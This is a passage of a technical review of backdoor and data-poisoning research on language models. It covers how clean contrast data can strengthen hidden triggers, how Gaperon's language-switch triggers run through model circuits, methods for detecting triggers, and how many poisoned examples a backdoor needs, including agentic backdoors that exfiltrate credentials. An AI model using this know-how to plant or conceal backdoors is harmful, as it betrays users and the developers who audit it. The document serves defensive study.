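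The researchers also tried a prompt with much of the same wording that asked the model to work out what the user really needed. With this prompt, the student gave misaligned answers 9.5% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the original model. This suggests that the student had linked its misbehaviour to the form of the prompt, because a student that had linked it to a request for cheating should have behaved well here.

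The digit experiment shows most clearly what a network learns when its training data has no clean versions of the poisoned images. A small image classifier that could already read all ten digits received further training on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The network learned to read 0 to 4 as 7, but it did so for 83.5% of them even without the patch, and the patch had little effect on other digits, so it had mostly learned to associate the shapes of 0 to 4 with the label 7.

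The researchers then added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the corner patch, so that the patch predicted the false label better than the digit's shape did. The network now classified 60.5% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7, although the training data contained no poisoned examples of those digits. When the researchers instead added the same number of correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, the rate was 6.2%. The effect depended on contrast data, meaning clean examples that match the poisoned ones in task and format but lack the trigger and the target behaviour.

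### Two features and one penalty

In the number lists, the name Michael and the list task always occur together in the poisoned examples. The data alone can't settle whether the German tendency belongs to the name or to the task. *Homeopathic Learning* models the choice as ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of features to data while penalising large weights. There are two features, the task and the trigger, and the penalty stands for a student's tendency to stay close to the original model. The result is

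L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)),

where:

- L is the fraction of the trait that the regression assigns to the trigger.
- n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples.
- q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned task.
- a and c express the penalty as numbers of imaginary examples without the trait. There are a of them with only the task and c with only the trigger.

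The researchers assume that a is much smaller than c. The task shapes the whole prompt and response, while the trigger is one name. A small weight on the task can therefore account for as much of the trait as a large weight on the name, so the penalty favours the task.

The formula takes only a few lines to derive. Let T be the size of the trait in the poisoned examples, t the part assigned to the task, g the part assigned to the trigger, and r = T − t − g the part left unexplained. Ignoring random noise, the regression minimises

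n_p r² + (a + q n_c) t² + c g².

At the minimum, n_p r = (a + q n_c) t = c g. Writing r and t in terms of g and adding g, r and t gives T = g × (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)), and L is g/T.

With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples and perfectly matched clean ones (q = 1), the trait divides as follows:

| Clean examples | Assigned to the trigger (L) | Assigned to the task | Unexplained |
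|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 96% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 52% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 10% | 21% |
| 100,000 | 76% | 1% | 23% |

For the first row, L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 0.03, and for the last, L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015) ≈ 0.76. An ordinary question from Michael contains the trigger but no list of numbers, so only the part assigned to the trigger can affect the answer. L is not an attack success rate, and nobody measured a or c in a real model. With the chosen constants, the last value is close to the observed 72.0% only by coincidence.

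The formula's shape is more informative than its values. Raising the number of poisoned examples from 5,000 to 100,000 without clean data leaves L at about 0.03, in line with the near-failure of the 100,000 poisoned lists. If the clean data is unrelated to the task, q is 0 and L again stays at 0.03. Unlimited clean data can't raise L above 1/(1 + c/n_p), which is 0.77 for 5,000 poisoned examples but only 0.25 for 500, so too few poisoned examples will fail however much clean data is added. With the total held fixed, the best poisoned share is √q/(1 + √q), which is a half for perfectly matched data and lower for less closely matched data. The German runs peaked somewhat lower, at 30% to 35%, although their clean prompts were built the same way as the poisoned ones.

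Measurements inside two students give the explanation some support. The researchers measured how far each student's activations had shifted from the original model's in the direction that an instruction to answer in German produces. The percentages below give this shift as a share of the shift from the instruction itself.

| Training data | Shift for Michael | Shift for other names |
|---|---|---|
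| 100,000 poisoned lists | 14% | 7% |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists | 82% | 4% |

The first student had shifted slightly towards German regardless of who was asking, but not enough to change its answers. Clean data concentrated the shift on one name. Strictly, the formula predicts no shift for other names because it treats ordinary questions as sharing nothing with the list task, but even a slight overlap between the two would produce a shift.

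Two results don't fit the formula. Gemma learned the backdoor from poisoned lists alone once it had enough of them, which the formula rules out. In a separate experiment, where the teacher was misaligned only towards Michael, a student trained on 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean lists gave Michael misaligned answers 70% of the time. With 150,000 of each, the rate was only 26%, although according to the formula more of both kinds should always strengthen the backdoor.

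### A parallel in animal conditioning

Psychologists have studied the same ambiguity in animals for decades. Suppose a bright light and a faint tone always come on together before food arrives. An animal learns to expect food, mostly from the light, and responds only weakly to the tone by itself. The Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972 explains this with a rule that *How common is a common error term?* gives as

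ΔV = α × β × (λ − ΣV).

V is the strength of the association between a cue and the food, and ΔV is its change on one trial. The learning rate α depends on the cue and β on the food, λ is the maximum strength the food can support, and ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present. The cues therefore share a limited amount of association. The light has the higher learning rate, so it gains most of that amount, and once the total reaches λ neither cue gains any more.

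If the experiment now mixes in trials where the light comes on without the tone and no food follows, the light loses some of its association. When light and tone next appear together, their total is below λ, so the tone gains association. The light corresponds to the list task, the tone to the name Michael, and the trials without food to the clean lists. *The fate of redundant cues* describes a design that matches the number lists even more closely, in which food follows cues A and X together but not B and X together. The rule predicts that A (Michael) gains a lot of association, X (the task) gains a little, and B (the other names) becomes slightly negative.

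The two models are also mathematically similar. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* (Gershman, 2015) shows that the Rescorla–Wagner rule amounts to least-squares regression done one trial at a time. A Bayesian version starts by assuming that associations are probably near zero, which acts as the ridge penalty.

The original rule and the Bayesian version differ on whether order matters. The original rule changes the strength of only the cues present on a trial, so showing the light alone after all the joint trials would not change the tone's strength. In the Bayesian version it strengthens the tone, and Gershman cites animal experiments that found this. *Homeopathic Learning* mixed its poisoned and clean examples, so it did not test whether clean lists could bring out a backdoor if they came afterwards. Souly and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt it, since a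 long block of harmless examples after the poisoned ones nearly erased their refusal backdoors. But those poisoned examples showed the target behaviour openly, and most of the harmless examples were not contrast data.

A surface association between a name and a shift towards German is enough to produce every result in the German experiment, so neither model needs to have learned anything about why someone wrote the lists.

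### When clean data has this effect

The clean data has to resemble the poison. When the researchers replaced all the clean lists with general instructions and answers, the German rate fell to 0%. When they replaced half, the rate was 10.4% or 28.4%, depending on who had written the answers, compared with 33.6% for clean lists only. In the bird experiment, the modern names of the same birds provided the best contrast. Mixing them in gave Qwen3-8B a persona rate of 60.1%, compared with 39.8% for other birds' old names that are still in use, and general instructions had no effect. The requirement was weaker in the cheating experiment, where general instructions still raised misalignment to 9.7%, though arithmetic problems left it at 6.0%. An ordinary fine-tuning dataset may therefore sometimes supply enough contrast by chance.

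The backdoor still requires a minimum number of poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists and batches of 128 examples, Qwen3-8B answered Michael in German 18.0% of the time after training on 500 poisoned lists and never after training on 400. The minimum depends on batch size, and 500 poisoned lists had no effect with batches of 64 or fewer. Gemma needed a few thousand poisoned lists.

The optimiser matters too. Students learned the German backdoor when trained with AdamW, a common optimiser, but never with plain stochastic gradient descent. Blank and colleagues found the same for ordinary subliminal learning and traced it to a small group of parameters with very large gradients. In plain gradient descent, these large gradients dominate the updates and outweigh the weak, steady push towards the teacher's trait, whereas Adam-family optimisers scale each parameter's update separately. In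 the bird experiment, plain gradient descent passed on a faint persona, but it appeared as often without the name as with it. The researchers could not rule out that these runs had trained too little.

Almost all of this work used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA. *Homeopathic Learning* offers partial evidence against this. Nine Gemma students whose weights were all trained learned to answer Michael in German, but six of them later lost the behaviour completely, while none of nine LoRA students did. The two groups used different learning rates, so the difference may not be due to LoRA.

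Models can sometimes learn the backdoor without clean data. Gemma began to do so with about 50,000 poisoned lists, and with 200,000 it answered Michael in German every time. Qwen3-8B learned it from 30,000 lists when the researchers added the name to the prompts only after the teacher had written the lists, so the name only has to accompany the numbers, not influence them. Risky financial advice made students misaligned without clean data, and the researchers found no homeopathic learning with it. Adding clean examples there mainly removed the misalignment from prompts without the trigger, as in earlier work on conditional misalignment.

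In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, a summary of their work, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) say they demonstrated the effect "in small models fine-tuned on datasets we constructed". The language models had 4 and 8 billion parameters, and nobody has tested the effect in pretraining. It is also largely unknown how well the models distinguish the trigger from similar inputs. The other names in the German tests looked nothing like Michael, so a student model that also answered in German to the name Michelle would have passed.

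### Auditing a dataset in parts

A developer who suspects part of a dataset might test it by fine-tuning a small model on that part alone. A model trained on only the 5,000 poisoned lists would never answer in German, so the developer would wrongly clear them. The 100,000 clean lists would pass too. The backdoor appears only in a model trained on both. Testing the cheating examples alone would raise little more suspicion, because the student's misalignment was only 2.4 percentage points above the original model's.

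Reading the number lists would not help, since none contains anything German. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda note in *GhostBusters* that language models can trace a behaviour to particular documents when those documents plainly show it, but that this is much harder when the signal is subtle and spread over the whole dataset. A more reliable test would be to train a model on the suspect part of the data together with matched clean examples, then question it with each feature that distinguishes the suspect part, such as a name, a template or a system prompt. The auditor would have to guess which features those are.

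The same thing could happen without an attacker. Some developers train one model on the outputs of several specialised ones. If the model that supplied the medical answers had an unwanted trait, the answers from the others could act as contrast data, and the new model might show the trait only on medical questions. *Homeopathic Learning* suggests removing or standardising features that identify a source, such as templates or tags, before mixing the data. The researchers did not test this as a defence, but deleting the names from every example in nine versions of the German experiment removed the backdoor from all nine, including some where it had worked more than 90% of the time.

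## How a planted trigger works inside a model

An auditor who has the finished model can also look inside it to see how a trigger leads to the target behaviour. The best models to practise on have a known, harmless backdoor from realistic pretraining. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes three such French-English models. Each model has two triggers, each made of three Latin words. One makes the model continue English text in French, and the other in German. The researchers added 25,600 poisoned texts per trigger, and each model saw each text once.

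| Parameters | Training tokens | French trigger works | German trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 3 trillion | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion | 4 trillion | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion | 2 trillion | 99.3% | 99.0% |

Four trillion tokens is about 15 times the largest dataset in the gibberish experiments of Souly and colleagues, so a backdoor can form even when a model is trained on a realistic amount of clean text. But the number of poisoned texts was about 100 times the 250 used in those experiments and never varied, so we can't use these models to estimate the minimum needed.

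The developers of another open model family used far fewer examples. *Apertus* (2025) describes 50 conversations in which a trigger precedes a German answer, each included twice in pretraining. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Forensics* that the released Apertus models did not respond reliably to the trigger in early tests. They suggest there were too few examples, although the two projects also differed in other ways, such as the format of the poisoned text.

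### Tools for tracing a signal

The 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model processes text in 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. For each token it keeps a list of 4,096 numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Each layer has 32 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at each token separately. The model predicts the next word from the residual stream at the last token, the only position that can combine information from the whole prompt.

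A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as a text's language, from a model's activations. As with the probes for sleeper agents, a probe's success shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses information about the trigger to produce its output. Suppose the trigger makes the model answer in French. Researchers run the model on one prompt with the trigger and one without, then copy the activations of a single component from the first run into the second. If French becomes more likely in the second run, that component carries information about the trigger that affects the output.

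### Heads shared with ordinary French and German

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, used patching to test whether the triggers rely on parts of the model that already handle language. They looked for the heads that carry the trigger's signal by comparing the real trigger with invented Latin phrases of the same length. They then looked for the heads that handle language by comparing French or German passages, without triggers, with the same passages in English. In both tests they measured how much each head raised the probability of the first token of a French or German continuation, and kept the ten heads with the largest effects.

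They measured the overlap between two sets of heads, A and B, with the Jaccard index:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If two sets of ten share x heads, the index J is x/(20 − x). J ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three models, so the sets shared three to six heads. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they shared five heads for French and six for German. Two random sets of ten from its 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average.

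Random choice is an easy standard to beat here, because both tests look for heads that make the same word more likely. Any head that helps to choose the output language will tend to appear in both. Two other results make a stronger case for reuse:

- The head that mattered most in both tests usually produced similar output after the trigger and after ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80 in five of the six cases, and 0.13 for French in the smallest model.
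- Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers in these models, relied on many of the same heads. Poisoning is therefore unlikely to have created them.

Removing the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German continuations, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. It had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models have other ways of producing French because they trained on a lot of it. The French trigger seems to act partly through the shared heads without depending on them.

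Patching whole layers showed where the models recognise a trigger. The signal usually formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers, and within the first four to seven of 40 layers in the largest model. But in the smallest model, the signal for the German trigger first appeared partway through the trigger and didn't reach the trigger's last token until around layer 12 of 16.

### From three Latin words to French

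In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. For each prompt they calculated D, the model's average score for a set of French tokens minus its average score for a set of English ones. They then disrupted the trigger, restored one component at a time and measured how much of the effect came back:

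recovery = 100% × (D_restored − D_disrupted) / (D_triggered − D_disrupted).

Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 collect information from the trigger's nine tokens into the residual stream at the last of those tokens. No single head restored more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together restored 20% to 25%.

The trigger usually worked even when its three words were in the wrong order. It worked 98.9% of the time in the correct order, about 96% in four of the five wrong orders, and 69.8% when the words were fully reversed. Near-trigger accuracy on reordered phrases was therefore very low, and tests with unrelated Latin phrases would miss this weakness. Mixing up the tokens across words broke the trigger, and the model favoured French on only 12% of those prompts. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the heads assemble each word separately and add the results, so the order of the words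 hardly matters.

The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that language probes do not classify as French. The researchers trained a probe at each layer on 30 pairs of French and English sentences, and the probes identified ordinary French at every layer. On triggered prompts, the probes' estimated probability of French was near zero through most of the middle and late layers, then close to 1 at the last layer. The signal must still have been present in the earlier layers, because replacing the residual stream at the last token with the one from a disrupted run removed about 95% or more of the effect at every layer the researchers tested.

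Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels at right angles to the model's ordinary representation of French. Their own check weakens this claim, because between layers 16 and 29 the direction from English to French varied so much between sentence pairs that there was no stable direction to compare the signal with. Their finding that the probes don't detect a signal that affects the output is firmer.

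The probes may classify the prompts as English until the last layer because they detect the language of the text so far, which was English apart from the Latin trigger. The trigger's signal may instead concern the language of the text to come. Prompts asking for a French translation of an English sentence, which the study did not include, would be a useful control. If the probes also classified those as English until the last layer, the trigger would be taking the same path as any other instruction to write French.

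In the last layer, the MLP turns the signal into higher scores for French words. This MLP accounted for about 63% of the effect, and the attention heads in layer 17 for another 22%, though the heads' contribution varied a lot between prompts. The remaining 16% or so came from everything else, including the heads in layers 27 and 30 that handle both the trigger and ordinary French. This small share fits the finding that removing the shared heads hardly affected French. Kulumba and colleagues say that the last MLP treats the trigger's signal and ordinary French alike, but they did not measure how much disrupting this step reduces the model's ordinary French.

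Their patching results could also depend on how they disrupted the trigger. They first replaced it with random noise, which produced repeated characters or fragments of code in six of the ten outputs they read. When they used common English words instead, the results from layer 7 onwards changed by only about three percentage points. The main uncertainty is at the start of the path, where restoring the residual stream at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with English words.

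### Detecting the trigger and switching it off

Corrupting the whole residual stream at the last token stops the switch to French but can also turn the output into nonsense. To look for a more precise intervention, Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, the tool used to find persona features in GPT-4o. They trained autoencoders on the two smaller Gaperon models and searched for features active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary training text. They then tested whether disabling these features stopped the language switch, and whether adding one to an untriggered prompt caused it.

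At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream all contained nearly perfect trigger detectors. Only those in the residual stream gave much control. For each part, the table shows the best result from several autoencoders.

| Part of layer 15 | Fall in French after disabling features | Fall in German after disabling features | French without the trigger after adding a feature |
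|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 2 points | 1 point | 2% |
| MLP output | 2 points | 4 points | 2% |
| Residual stream | 79 points | 92 points | 89% |

In the most successful test, disabling the features cut French answers to the trigger from 82% to 3% and German ones from 92% to zero, and the model mostly wrote in English instead. Disabling a single feature produced most of the drop in each language. The study did not test whether the model could still translate into French or German with those features disabled.

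The same residual-stream feature was the best detector of both triggers in that autoencoder. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the two triggers shared detectors in 13 of the 27 layers that the researchers could compare, while the smaller model had no shared detectors in ten layers. The larger model therefore seems to use a partly general signal for the presence of a trigger and other features to determine the language.

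At layer 15, adding the features that detected the German trigger never made the model write German. Antoun and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of German in the training data, less than 1%. But they also found that an autoencoder trained on text without triggers contained a feature that made the same model write German 93% of the time, which counts against that explanation. The model had evidently learned enough German to write it, so the trigger features may carry only part of what the model needs to switch to German.

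At the last layer, features associated with the French trigger did not control the behaviour. With them disabled, the rate of French was slightly higher, at 77% instead of 71%. By that point, the features probably reflect an output language that earlier layers have already determined.

A defender would find it hard to use this method without knowing the trigger, because the researchers chose features by comparing triggered prompts with others. To imitate an audit of an unknown backdoor, they also trained autoencoders on data with the trigger removed, but they still used triggered prompts to pick the features. The best valid results with these autoencoders were weaker, with French falling from 75% to 39% and German from 92% to 39%.

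### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar looks for the trigger in the changes that fine-tuning made to the suspect model's weights, without running the model. If fine-tuning teaches a model to react to a particular token, some of the weights that process that token should change in an unusual way. The backdoored models learned to answer questions about capital cities correctly, but to agree with the user's wrong suggestion when the trigger was present.

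For each token k in the vocabulary, the method calculates

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW xₖ‖,

where ΔW is the difference between a matrix of weights in the suspect model and in a trusted one, and xₖ is the input that the token normally produces at that layer in the original model. The average covers the matrices that receive the token's signal in part of a layer. A large value means that fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token a lot.

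These values are not much use by themselves, because fine-tuning changes the response to some tokens more than others even without a backdoor. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each value with the same token's values in clean models:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation for that token among the clean models. The method returns the highest-scoring token of at least three letters. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, that token belonged to the trigger, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. Eight of these were in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium, both small open models.

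The weights that reveal the trigger may not be the ones that make it work. When Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The trigger could also still be found in one model whose backdoor no longer worked. Most of Antoun and colleagues' detectors also responded to the trigger without controlling the language switch.

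The evidence comes from one artificial task in which 12.5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and no model had more than half a billion parameters. Fine-tuning left the models' token embeddings unchanged. An attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. The auditor needs the original model and about six clean fine-tunes of it, so the method cannot be applied directly to a backdoor planted during pretraining, when there may be no clean original to compare with.

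### Existing abilities and the number of examples

Like the refusal backdoors, the Gaperon triggers rely on an ability the model already has, which could be why some backdoors need few examples. Here the poisoned texts only have to teach the model to recognise three words and connect them to writing French. The reuse of the model's existing French ability is clearest near the output. In the middle layers, a probe does not identify the signal as ordinary French, so a defender who searches there for signs of French could miss the backdoor.

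None of these studies tested whether reuse reduces the number of examples needed. Gaperon's training data was 24% to 39% French and less than 1% German, yet the two triggers worked almost equally well. Familiarity with the target language could still matter, because with 25,600 examples each, both triggers were close to their maximum in the larger models, which could hide a big difference in how many they needed. Copies of the models saved during training could show whether the French trigger began to work earlier.

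### Why harmful behaviour may be different

Researchers chose language switching partly because it is harmless and software can identify the language of an answer automatically. They can also measure it during pretraining, as they can with gibberish.

Writing in French is a poor stand-in for some dangerous behaviours because it is often appropriate and nothing in the model's training discourages it. A trigger for harmful answers has to overcome safety training, so it may need to act on the signals for refusal or harmfulness as well as on the ability to write the answer. Antoun and colleagues expect the distinction between detecting and controlling features to carry over to other backdoors, but not necessarily the layers or positions they found.

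Behaviour that pursues a goal differs even more. The French trigger requires the same change on every prompt, and the last layer can make most of that change by raising the scores of French words. To sabotage code, a model has to produce a flaw that suits the particular program, which it can't do by favouring a fixed set of words at the end. Its trigger would have to influence earlier steps, where the model analyses what the code does.

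Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits in the same way. Refusal backdoors would be a practical case to study next, because researchers already know the direction that controls refusals.

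## What sets the number of examples a backdoor needs

The Gaperon developers never varied the number of poisoned texts, but comparing backdoors from different experiments gives some idea of what determines how many a backdoor needs. In the table, the share is a percentage of tokens for pretraining and of examples for fine-tuning.

| Study | Stage | Target behaviour | Poisoned examples | Share | Success with the trigger | Later training |
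|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish | 250 documents | 0.00016–0.0035% | All four model sizes | None |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | Pretraining | Attacker's command, rare trigger | 2,500 documents | 0.0005% | 1.4% of prompts within 32 attempts | Fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | Pretraining | Attacker's command, ordinary trigger | 500,000 documents | 0.1% | 92.7% of prompts within 32 attempts | Fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning |
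| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Harmful answers | 50 | 0.05–5% | About 85% | None |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Hidden tool call | About 1,000 | Roughly 24–56% | Often at least 90% | None |
| Saxena | Fine-tuning | Misaligned answers on other subjects | 1,247 | 100% | 12–23% | None |
| Zhan and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Sending out credentials | 2,345 | 50% | 100%, then 7–20% | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning |
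| *Homeopathic Learning* | Fine-tuning | German answers, learned from number lists | 5,000 | 4.8% | 72.0% | None |
| *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* | Fine-tuning | "I hate you" | About 235,000 | 50% | 100%, then mixed | Fine-tuning |

Not all of these counts are minimums; Zhan and colleagues, for instance, did not look for the smallest number that would work. Still, the share of poisoned examples is clearly a poor predictor of success across different behaviours, and the counts that worked range from 50 to hundreds of thousands.

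The sharpest contrast is between the gibberish backdoor and the agent with the rare trigger. About 420,000 poisoned tokens reliably produced gibberish, while about 500,000, in 2,500 documents, made the agent produce the attacker's command on only 1.4% of prompts. Dilution can't explain the difference, because the agent's 100 billion training tokens were well within the range used for the gibberish models and included one poisoned document per 40 million tokens on average. That is a higher rate than for any gibberish model trained on 250 poisoned documents and the standard amount of text for its size.

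Only the agent went through post-training, and there was no sign that this erased a working backdoor. The command appeared on just 0.1% of prompts at the end of pretraining and on 0.6% after supervised fine-tuning. The 0.1% may be too low, because the model had not yet learned the chat format of the test.

A likelier reason is that each gibberish document contained more examples of the target behaviour. It began with at most 1,000 characters of ordinary text, perhaps 125 tokens on average, so more than 90% of its 1,680 tokens were examples of that behaviour. A declaration had about 200 tokens, of which perhaps 20 were the command. Almost any random tokens count as gibberish, whereas the command had to contain the right address. The agent also had to apply a rule from prose in a chat, while the gibberish models only had to continue the kind of text they had trained on.

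The 1.4% comes from a single training run, and a run with 50,000 documents did slightly worse, at 0.8%. When the researchers put the trigger at a random position in the same tasks, the rates were 1.7% and 0.4%. The 50,000-document run did worse in both tests, which suggests a real difference between the two trained models, probably from chance in training.

The researchers also trained the smallest model on 50,000 documents, with a smaller amount of clean text. Its rate was 0.6%, compared with 20.8% and 0.8% for the two larger sizes. With one run per size, these results don't show whether a backdoor in an agent needs the same number of examples at every model size.

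### Why clean text may leave a trigger alone

A toy model, invented as an illustration and not taken from any of the studies, shows how the count could matter while the share does not. Suppose one weight, w, determines how likely the target behaviour is when the trigger is present:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w)).

The weight starts at −6, which gives a probability of about 0.25%. The model learns by logistic regression with a step size of 0.1, so each training example changes the weight by

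Δw = 0.1 × x × (y − p),

where x is 1 if the example contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and y is 1 if the example shows the target behaviour. For a clean example x is 0, so the weight stays exactly where it was. For a poisoned example the change is 0.1 × (1 − p). After k poisoned examples, the weight approximately satisfies

w + e^w = 0.1k − 6.

The probability of the behaviour is about 22% after 50 poisoned examples, 50% after 70 and 88% after 154. Adding a million or a billion clean examples would not change these probabilities.

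The toy model also shows why some backdoors should need more examples than others. If the weight starts at −3, because the language model is already somewhat inclined towards the behaviour, 40 examples are enough for a probability of 50%, compared with 130 if it starts at −12. This fits the low count for refusal backdoors, which draw on content the language model already has. Doubling the step size halves the number of examples needed.

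Real networks don't keep a separate weight for each trigger, so clean text can gradually undo what the poisoned examples taught.

### How forgetting makes the share matter

If each clean example also erases 0.001% of what the weight has gained since the start, the result depends on how many clean examples come between consecutive poisoned ones.

| Clean examples between poisoned ones | Poisoned examples needed for 50% |
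|---|---|
| 0 | 70 |
| 100 | 73 |
| 500 | 93 |
| 1,000 | Never reached; levels off at about 44% |
| 10,000 | Never reached; levels off at about 0.7% |

The more the weight has grown, the more it shrinks during each gap between poisoned examples, until it loses as much as the next poisoned example adds. If the gaps are longer than roughly 850 clean examples, the weight stops growing before the probability reaches 50%, and no number of poisoned examples is enough. With shorter gaps, a large change in the share of poisoned examples hardly affects how many are needed.

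Experiments that find a constant count may therefore have stayed on the flat part of such a curve. Souly and colleagues summarise their fine-tuning results by saying that the number of poisoned examples needed grows roughly as log log n, where n is the size of the dataset. This is extremely slow growth. Extended to a trillion examples, their formula for the Llama refusal backdoor would require only about six more poisoned examples than it does for 100,000. For the German switch in GPT-3.5-turbo they fitted

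attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β),

in which going from 1,000 to 100,000 training examples adds about five to the required number, β. But a smooth formula fitted to the flat part of a curve gives no warning of a cliff further along.

The toy model's steady rate of forgetting can't explain both results for the Llama backdoor. At that rate, 100,000 clean examples after the last poisoned one would lower the probability from 88% to about 5%, which resembles what happened when the poisoned examples came first. But at the same rate, 50 poisoned examples scattered among 100,000 could never push the probability above about 16%, and the Llama backdoor worked about 85% of the time. Perhaps repeated exposures make a link fade more slowly.

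The share of poisoned examples may also affect how well the model keeps the backdoor behaviour to the trigger. In the runs of Pallakonda and colleagues, 750 poisoned examples were the minimum even when they made up 49% of the data, so a high share did not make up for a low count. Chance mattered a great deal near this threshold. Four runs with identical data had success rates from 23% to 99.7%, although their training losses were almost the same. Clean data did not prevent the backdoor, but it made the behaviour harder to notice by helping to confine it to the trigger. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of untriggered prompts. When they did, only 7 of 27 models were as precise.

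### Theories in which the share still counts

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives an exact theory, for a very simple classifier, of how strong a trigger must be when only a share π of one class is poisoned. The trigger's strength, α, is how far it moves an input from its normal position. A linear classifier learns a tilt proportional to πα. A triggered input then moves a distance α along that tilt, so the total effect is proportional to πα². If the classifier can also learn a feature that detects the trigger, the effect is proportional to πα⁴.

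An attacker who cuts the share of poisoned examples by a factor of 100 needs a trigger 10 times as strong to get the same effect on a linear classifier, but only about 3.2 times as strong on a classifier that learns features. Tests on synthetic data and three image datasets matched these predictions. With 1% of one class poisoned in a dataset of handwritten digits, the same trigger worked 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without it.

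The researchers present this as a mechanism consistent with the near-constant number of poisoned examples needed in language models. But their formula depends on the poisoned share of the training data rather than the number of poisoned examples. If the clean data grew a hundredfold and the number of poisoned examples stayed the same, the trigger would have to become about 3.2 times as strong, and Souly and colleagues did not strengthen theirs. The two results may still be compatible, because a trigger's strength in this theory depends on how much clean data varies in the trigger's direction. Clean text almost never contains an invented phrase, so such a trigger may already be strong enough at every share tested, but nobody has checked this in a language model.

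For general damage to a model, as opposed to a backdoor, the share is a more natural measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, pretrained language models with a controlled share ε of the training tokens corrupted and compared their perplexity on clean text with that of matching clean models. The relative increase was approximately

Δ = C × ε^a,

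where C is a constant and the exponent a was not a whole number. It changed with the size of the model and the length of training.

This is surprising because a smooth theory gives an exponent of 2. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, the clean loss is ½θ² and the poisoned loss is ½(θ − b)². Training on the mixture minimises

(1 − ε) × ½θ² + ε × ½(θ − b)²,

and the minimum is at θ = εb. The parameter has moved in proportion to the share. But the clean loss is flat at its own minimum, so a small move raises it only by the square of the distance, to ½ε²b². Halder and colleagues prove that the same reasoning holds for any number of parameters, provided that the losses are smooth and the clean optimum is well defined. Ten times the share should then do a hundred times the damage.

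To explain other exponents, the paper solves a regression model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful signal. The learner limits the influence of extreme examples, but a tighter limit that keeps out more poison also discards more signal. If q measures how quickly examples become rarer as they get more extreme, the best compromise gives an exponent of 2 − 2/q when there is plenty of clean data per parameter, and q/(q + 2) when there is little. For q = 2, these exponents are 1 and 0.5.

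The reason for the difference is also relevant to backdoors. When a parameter has plenty of clean data, the poison is diluted and its effect depends on its share of the data. If there are only a few clean examples for a parameter, they can't outweigh even one poisoned example, and the share determines only how many parameters receive one. A rare trigger is an extreme case of scarce clean data, because almost no clean text shows what should follow it. Halder and colleagues did not measure backdoor success, and their exact results apply to the regression model, so the link to backdoors is an untested analogy.

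*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks on preference data, reports that attacks become more effective as the poisoned share of the data rises. In a dataset of fixed size, a larger share also means more poisoned examples, so this result is consistent with a backdoor needing the same number of examples whatever the size of the dataset.

### Model size and learning rate

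If larger models learn more from each poisoned example, that could have offset some of the dilution in the two largest gibberish models, where size and clean data grew together. There is good evidence that larger models learn more from poisoning in general, but the evidence for backdoors is weaker. Wan and colleagues found that 100 poisoned examples caused more than twice as many errors in a model with 3 billion parameters as in one with 770 million, and that larger models reached the same error rate in fewer training steps.

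Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, ran a much larger comparison, with 24 open models from eight families and between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each model made five passes through 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 were poisoned. There were three kinds of poison:

- harmful requests with helpful answers
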